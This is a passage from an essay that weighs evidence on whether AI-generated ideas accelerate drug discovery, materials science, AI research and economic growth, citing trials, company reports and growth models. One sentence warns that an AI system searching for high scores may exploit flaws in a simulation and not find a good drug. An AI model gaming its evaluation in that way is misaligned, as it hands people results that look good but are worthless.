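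The paper gives four main explanations. New drugs have to beat a growing list of good, cheap old ones; regulators have become more cautious; companies spent freely while profits were high; and the industry overestimated what basic research and mass screening could achieve. Only the last concerns the supply of candidate drugs, so not all of the decline can be counted as evidence that more candidates are useless. But the decline does show that a vast increase in candidates was not enough to offset the other problems.

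Scannell and Bosley (2016) offered a reason in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They built a mathematical model of drug discovery in which companies screen candidates with an imperfect test, such as a cell culture or a sick mouse. The most important factor is the test's predictive validity, the correlation between its results and the results in patients. They found that raising this correlation by 0.1 could be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

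Predictive validity is the same as selection accuracy, so the earlier formula gives a similar answer. With 10,000 candidates, raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.4 improves the expected quality of the chosen candidate slightly more than screening a million candidates at 0.3 would.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of the industry's tests has fallen because good tests fall out of use. A test that predicts well soon leads to good drugs, and then there is little reason to keep studying the disease. Companies are left with conditions such as Alzheimer's, for which animal tests predict human results poorly. This is a hypothesis, as nobody has measured validity over the decades, but much preclinical evidence is misleading. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, an attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies confirmed the main findings of only six. *Rewiring Drug Research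 and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites an estimate that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised human trials.

Better selection has helped where companies have managed it. AstraZeneca reported in 2018 that the share of candidates selected for development that completed Phase III rose from 4% to 19% after it stopped pursuing quantity. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics already linked the target to the disease. The decline described by Eroom's law seems to have stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, who reported this in 2020, attributed it partly to better information about which targets to choose.

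### AI-designed drugs in trials

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of how AI-discovered drugs perform in clinical trials. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, far above the usual rate. Four of the ten that had completed Phase II succeeded, close to the usual rate. If both success rates held and those of later stages didn't change, about 18 in 100 drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of eight.

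Ten trials are too few to rely on, since four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Still, the pattern makes sense, because AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which is what Phase I tests. There is much less evidence that it has become good at identifying which targets matter in a disease.

One promising exception is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients published in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit. Other AI companies have had failures. BenevolentAI's eczema drug did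 no better than a placebo in 2023. In 2025, Recursion dropped its leading candidate, a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in Phase III trials in late 2025, may be the AI-designed drug furthest along in development. Its designers used physical simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

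### Proposals from Co-Scientist and Robin

Contrary to the abundance argument, Google DeepMind (2026) describes the search for "needle-in-a-haystack ideas" as a significant bottleneck. Its Co-Scientist is a team of LLM agents that propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and revise the best. *Nature* published it in May 2026 together with Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia, both developers intend their systems to assist researchers, not replace them.

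Experts chose which of Co-Scientist's proposals to test. For acute myeloid leukaemia, they tried five existing drugs that already had some supporting evidence, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of three candidates that were more speculative also did so. For liver scarring, Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue.

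That makes six successes in eleven, a much higher rate than DeepScientist's one in fifty. But experts had picked the eleven from longer lists, and many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish do nothing for patients. Because the leukaemia drugs are existing drugs, doctors already know a good deal about their safety, so developing a new use for them can sometimes take several years less.

Robin looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments and Robin analysed the data. After a first round with about ten drugs, it recommended a follow-up experiment and then a second set of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which is used in Japan to treat glaucoma, made the cells clear much more debris. The work took a small team a few months,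 but ripasudil still needs a trial in people with dry macular degeneration.

Co-Scientist also reproduced an answer that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had not yet published. The group had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. This comparison overstates Co-Scientist's advantage, because the ten years included the experiments that showed the explanation was right, and the researchers had given Co-Scientist an earlier paper of theirs that contained an important clue. Even so, a good guess at the start might have saved them many unsuccessful experiments.

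### 108 strategies against one protein

In July 2026 Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist how to target MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Drug developers have tried and failed to do this for decades. Overnight, Co-Scientist read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them, according to Infobae's account of a feature by Elie Dolgin in *Nature* that September.

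Co-Scientist's remaining idea was to glue together the clusters of proteins that help to switch on the MYC gene, until the cell could no longer read the DNA. By contrast, a company co-founded by Pertl's supervisor is trying to dissolve these clusters. Kalon Overholt, a colleague of Pertl's, said that the laboratory's researchers had never thought of anything like Co-Scientist's idea.

Before the run, however, Pertl and Overholt had spent almost an hour correcting the system. It had mistaken the drug's target, the clusters, for the drug itself, and had assumed that the clusters always switch genes on, when some switch them off. Without those corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem. When Pertl repeated the request some weeks later with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis.

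This example strongly supports Hanson's argument, since the laboratory had a striking new idea and could not afford to test it. But the second run also shows a shortage of ideas that a student could test cheaply. An experienced supervisor is valuable partly for having such ideas, and in this case the machine produced none.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as a strange repeated sequence in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

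Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed the pattern, because such software finds only the features it was programmed to look for.

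The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. The company claims to have discovered the repeats beside it and a partner protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He thinks either that information about it reached the model in training or, more likely, that Anthropic's search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. Anthropic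 did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

The dispute matters more for who deserves credit than for the speed of innovation. If Mestre is right, people already had the finding, and Claude at most sped up its publication. If Anthropic is right, this is another multiple discovery, and the gain is about the same.

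The history of CRISPR suggests how much work may remain after someone notices a pattern. Japanese researchers reported the repeats in 1987. Other biologists worked out in the 2000s that they belonged to an immune system, Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed in 2012 how to turn it into a programmable tool, and the first CRISPR treatment won approval in 2023, 36 years after the first report. The key idea of using CRISPR as a tool came 25 years after that report, so a machine that could have had the idea in 1990 might have saved far more time than one that spotted the repeats.

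### Predicted crystals and real ones

The gap between proposing something and making it is even wider in materials science. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal will be stable, produced 2.2 million candidate structures. The company called about 380,000 of these the most stable and said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a battery maker also needs to know how well a crystal conducts ions and what it costs to produce. Google DeepMind identified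 528 potential lithium-ion conductors, but these were also predictions.

A robotic laboratory might work through such a list faster than people can. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes powders, heats them, examines the products with X-rays and revises the recipe if necessary. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. At that pace, one A-Lab would need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's most stable candidates.

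Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of its products were probably known compounds in which the atoms are arranged less neatly than in the predicted crystals. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, granted that a person could analyse the data more carefully but defended the system as a demonstration of autonomous synthesis. The robot did make materials quickly, but the failure lay in interpreting them, and a laboratory that misreads its results has less testing capacity than its speed suggests.

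In 2025, MIT disowned a widely cited 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which claimed that AI had sharply increased discoveries in a company's materials laboratory. MIT said it had no confidence in the study's data, so its results can't be used as evidence.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei, who expects more from AI in biology than almost anyone, also wrote one of the clearest accounts of what will hold it back. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors that limit what additional intelligence can achieve:

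1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster because a clever machine is waiting for them.
2. Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and thinking cannot replace them.
3. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent mind can predict them only slightly better than people can.
4. People impose constraints, such as the laws that govern clinical trials, and they may be slow to change their habits.
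5. Physical laws set limits that no one can break.

He nevertheless predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He reasons that much of the progress has come from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, often made by the same few people, which suggests to him that skill was scarce as well as data. He also expects AI to get around most of the limits eventually, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on living animals. The tenfold speed-up is his guess, not a calculated figure, and it assumes AI that can direct experiments and improve methods as well as have ideas.

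DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from a similar premise but focuses on what would become scarce. He supposes that machines do almost all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. Four things would then be scarce, in what he calls the "scarcity inversion": choosing worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, working out which claims the evidence supports, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

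His hypothetical search for a material that can survive an extreme environment shows how these limits combine. Agents generate 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and only two fit into the measuring instrument's schedule. Even if the agents generated 100,000 compositions, only two would be measured.

Simulations that picked better materials would still help, as better ideas did in the 100-day project. DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that capable agents should make selection and validation easier too. He replies that reasoning cannot supply legitimate authority or a measurement that nobody has made. That is true, but it leaves open how many measurements a good reasoner would need. His essay is a thought experiment without data on this question, and its conclusion suits national laboratories, which own the scarce instruments.

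### How far better selection could go

AI has made the largest difference in the early stages, when researchers select candidates. In *Arc Discoveries*, Patrick Collison describes Germinal, an AI method for designing antibodies that was developed at an institute he co-founded. He reports that up to 22% of its designs bind to their target, so researchers can screen perhaps a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. An antibody that binds to its target is still a long way from being a medicine.

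Judging hypotheses about disease is harder. DeBardeleben cites a 2026 study by Rajwal and colleagues in which even the better of two automatic methods for ranking hypotheses was far from reliable. A model can learn to design antibodies from thousands of quick binding tests, but the industry completes relatively few Phase II trials a year, and each takes years to produce results.

Simulations and old data can rule out many poor candidates. Tomašev and colleagues support using both as filters but argue against treating them as substitutes for experiments. Medical records show what happened under past treatment but often can't establish what caused it. Simulations simplify the world, so an AI system that searches for high scores may exploit a flaw in the simulation instead of finding a good drug.

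Better ideas can also make tests cheaper, which may be the strongest part of the reply. The better a drug works, the fewer patients a trial needs. To detect a small improvement, a fifth of a standard deviation, a typical trial needs about 390 patients in each group. If the drug works twice as well, about 100 are enough. Amodei makes this point, and he thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work.

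Covid vaccines show that testing can be much faster than usual. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. It worked so well that the first analysis needed only 95 infections among about 30,000 volunteers. The virus was also spreading quickly enough for infections to accumulate, and governments had paid for manufacturing in advance. Testing still took up most of those eleven months, but that was far less than the usual ten years.

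Safety testing sets a firmer limit. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, no matter how clever the drug's designer is. If a side effect takes five years to appear, researchers have to follow patients for at least that long. Volunteers are also limited, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that treatments for ever narrower groups of patients would make trials harder to fill.

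So far companies have mostly used AI outside the laboratory. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it delivering value in the wet lab.

Perhaps the most valuable idea AI could produce in medicine is a faster way to tell whether a treatment works. In the 1990s, regulators began to accept the amount of HIV in a patient's blood as evidence that a drug worked, so companies no longer had to wait to see who fell ill or died. Long trials had first shown that the measure could be trusted. In 2021, American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although its trials had given conflicting evidence on whether it slowed patients' decline. Its maker discontinued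 the drug three years later.

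## AI research, where new ideas could improve the source of ideas

A better way to build AI systems leads to better AI systems, which could help find a still better way. The argument that creative AI would make innovation accelerate depends on this loop. A new drug, by contrast, helps patients but does little to speed up the search for the next drug. If creative AI can make innovation accelerate anywhere, it is probably in AI research, because the ideas take the form of software and most of the tests run on computers.

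AI is already helping to improve AI on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, the system that improved on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, also found ways to cut an LLM's training time by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Making training twice as fast would take about 70 such savings.

### From a question to a better model

In 2017, most translation software processed sentences word by word. A team at Google questioned this approach and designed a neural network that processes all the words at once. They trained the larger version for three and a half days on eight chips, and it beat the best earlier results on a standard English–German test. Nearly all LLMs now use this design, called the transformer.

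The research cycle has four steps: choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Originality matters most in the first step, where the Google team dropped a rule that others took for granted. Writing code mainly takes skilled labour. Experiments need far more computing power today than in 2017, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

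"Research taste" is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Taste is a form of selection, and a researcher needs it again after each experiment. If a promising method fails, she has to decide whether the idea was wrong, the code had a bug, or the model was too small.

Much progress in AI has come from less striking ideas than the transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better methods since 2019 have together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an LLM from that year, by a factor of 700. It also cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most such progress comes from better training data. If he is right, patient work on data has done more than brilliant designs, much as Hanson would expect.

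### A feedback loop in software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would let those chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which would improve the software further. But each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

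The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It equals 1/*β* in the ideas production function, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom's estimates imply an *r* of only about 0.3. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes six months and that only the difficulty of finding ideas holds research back.

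| *r* | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 1.6 months | 9 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in *r* determines whether that takes two years or a generation.

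Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that LLM efficiency has been doubling about every six months. This is a compromise between two figures. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14), and the cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every four months. Since software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, Forethought concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

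Counting only researchers probably overstates *r*, because AI companies have also bought far more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count both and estimate that research effort and training efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an *r* of about 1, close to the threshold.

Even with an *r* below 1, full automation would bring a large one-off speed-up. Forethought expects that companies could soon run AI researchers that outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. It names two obstacles to further acceleration: training each new model can take months, and a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once.

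### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Experiments are AI research's equivalent of clinical trials. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains an accidental test of whether experiments or ideas for them are scarcer. In August 2026, the company found signs that its new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run it. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers used 17% more chips for the same kind of training on other models, and this increase offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments to try, as the abundance argument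 implies. OpenAI does not report how good those experiments were.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 (27 company-years) to see how each company changed its mix of staff and chips as prices changed. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that more researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips.

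But AI models grew much larger over the same years, so the price of an experiment close in size to the best current model rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of such experiments a company could run, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

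The next table shows the effect of this difference. It assumes that computing power stays fixed and that researchers account for a third of research costs, roughly the share that Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated for training AI models in 2024.

| Elasticity | Effect on research effort of 10 times the researchers | Of 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
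| 1 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 20 times |

The same data therefore imply that a hundredfold increase in AI researchers would either multiply research effort by 20 or have no effect on it. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed each company always spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year suggests it was about nine times as much. A constant error would not affect the elasticity, but the ratio may well have changed over the decade, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

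In reply to the objection about experiments, Forethought says that better methods also make experiments cheaper. That helps if researchers can keep testing on models of the same quality, but not if they have to test on models close to the best, because better methods improve the best models too. Whitfill and Wu point out that, in that case, the number of experiments a company can afford on such models stays the same.

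A company could escape this limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size could reliably predict how a method would perform in a full-sized model, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to make such predictions as fixed. If AI improved it, research would speed up even with an elasticity of zero, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Better ways to run small tests might therefore be the most valuable contribution of a creative AI.

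Some methods may help only in large models, though. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training methods had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might run out of methods that helped at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap could also exist because researchers expected to have more chips and so looked for methods suited to large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different methods.

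*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI can replace the human part of research, leaving experiments aside. In its model, better AI does more research per chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The difference between these effects matters when tasks can't easily replace one another. By the formula used earlier for creativity and testing, unlimited AI labour can at most double research output if half of the work requires people, and at most multiply it by ten if a tenth does. More efficient AI brings research closer to this limit, while more capable AI raises the limit. Research taste would set the limit if choosing what to try were the last task left to people.

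### How much of the work AI does

AI companies published many measurements of their own research in 2026. Most of them concern the amount of work that AI does.

Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at the highest level, where an AI system would also find the problem, decide what to do about it and put the solution into use without a person.

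The number measures delegation, since a person still gives the instruction. The method is also open to doubt. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff did them, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation.

A month earlier, Anthropic had written in a risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because if tasks that make up 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, and people's review of that code has become the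 slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI's September report has similar figures. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent can spend a day on something useless. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

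OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work people hand over to agents, not how many researchers agents could replace.

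Staff surveys are a more direct way to measure speed, but people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but self-reports are still unreliable. In a May review, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

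### Who decides what to try

People still make most of the choices that call for taste. OpenAI's report divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its researchers used agents more for all of these in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, because a decision to drop a project may take only one sentence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined the decisions themselves in about 400,000 coding sessions by people in many occupations. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

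This division of labour may reflect habit more than ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, whereas models from 2025 had won half the time. This is one of the few tests of taste, although Anthropic ran it on its own model. In *When AI builds itself*, the report that includes the comparison, Anthropic is more cautious about larger choices. It writes that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

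To see how original an AI system can be, researchers have to let it choose the idea too. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, and produces a paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major AI conference in 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

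The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, so the results partly reflected human taste. Yamada and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures, and they say it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps.

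Selecting good research is hard, even when the papers are finished. An automated reviewer predicted a conference's acceptance decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment also scored 66%.

Outsiders often can't tell whether autonomous research systems have produced new ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% reported any method of checking that their ideas were new.

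For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers in two cases. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. People had supplied the questions, so the failures came later in the research cycle. Two cases can't show how common such failures are, but they show that agents can complete every step without producing research that experts accept.

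Anthropic had better results with its own automated researchers, whose best methods beat ideas from 28 people on the seven problems those people covered. This is more direct evidence about creativity than the amount of code AI writes, because the machines had to find methods that worked. But comparing the machines' best methods with one group's ideas favours a system that can try many methods and keep the best.

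### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combined several such measurements to estimate whether AI research has begun to accelerate by itself. They measured model quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling research effort doubles training efficiency, which raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain would have to roughly double research effort again, or increase it by about 15% per point.

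For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity then, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

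The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only part of research effort, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple total research effort.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that training efficiency triples every year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that it improves tenfold when researchers count every part of the process. If that figure is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%. The engineers' 9% would exceed it, though the lower survey figures would still fall short. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is too small to rule it out. The effect per point has also been rising.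 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly argues that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Two members of the team wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better methods. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour.

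Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks only the low apples, much like Tao's jumping machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "growth spurt". If two parts of training each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double the efficiency of the whole. A part that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

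AI might also improve mainly at tasks that computers can check, such as making software run faster. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities "narrow" and the ones that raise economic output "broad". In their model, narrow capabilities can be enough to keep AI research accelerating while broad ones improve much more slowly. AI companies could then produce better and better programmers and mathematicians without a similar acceleration in medicine or manufacturing. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. So far, though, there is less evidence that AI can produce this kind of new idea than any other kind.

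## Whether ideas limit growth in the economy as a whole

If a shortage of ideas limits economic growth, a country that puts far more effort into producing ideas should grow faster. The United States has increased its research effort about 23-fold since the 1930s, but its total factor productivity (the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grows somewhat more slowly than it did then.

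Some economists conclude that each advance takes more research than the last, so growth continues only because research effort keeps rising. Others think researchers are as inventive as ever and that something else is holding growth back. Machines that produce ideas would help more if the first group is right.

### More research for the same growth

The main evidence for the first view comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which is also the source of the *β* of 3.1 in the ideas production function. They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by research effort. They measure effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment.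 Without this step, a budget that only kept pace with wages as the economy grew would look like an increase in effort.

Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year, but the research effort behind that growth had risen 18-fold by 2014. Deciding which research to count is hard because a company like Samsung works on much besides processors. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues counted the industry's research in several ways, and the increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold.

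They found a similar pattern almost everywhere else. The figures in the table come from the working paper and cover various periods between the 1930s and 2015.

| What researchers were trying to improve | Research effort | Research productivity | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity as a whole | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | up 5-fold | down 12-fold | 4.5 |
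| Cotton yields | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| Number of new drugs | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | |
| Breast cancer survival | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | |
| Sales of listed companies | up 4-fold | down 9-fold | 1.1 |

Cotton is the exception. For breast cancer, research effort is measured by the number of published clinical trials, and results by years of life saved. Each trial in the mid-1980s was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with less than one year by 2006. But research productivity had risen for a decade before it fell, so useful ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder to find.

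*β* is the rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so the rapid fall in their research productivity is mainly a result of how fast they have improved. Each doubling of chip density has required only about 15% more effort than the one before, while a doubling of technology in the economy as a whole requires 8.6 times as much effort as the one before.

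A *β* of 0.2 is far below the threshold of 1, so progress in chips would accelerate if better chips proportionally increased the effort going into chip research. However, doubling chip density adds much less to the economy than doubling overall productivity would, so rapid progress in chips need not bring rapid economic growth.

If Bloom and colleagues are right, research effort is in short supply and machine researchers would help. Charles Jones, who worked on the study, lists AI among the forces that could raise growth, along with "finding new Einsteins" in countries such as China and India. But the gains would not last without further increases in effort. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a gradual tenfold increase in effort would sustain today's growth rate for about 43 years. If all the extra effort came at once, growth would jump and then fade, leaving technology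 about twice as advanced as it would otherwise be. With a *β* of 3.1, sustaining productivity growth of 10% a year would require research effort to rise by about 34% a year. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, though computing power might for a while.

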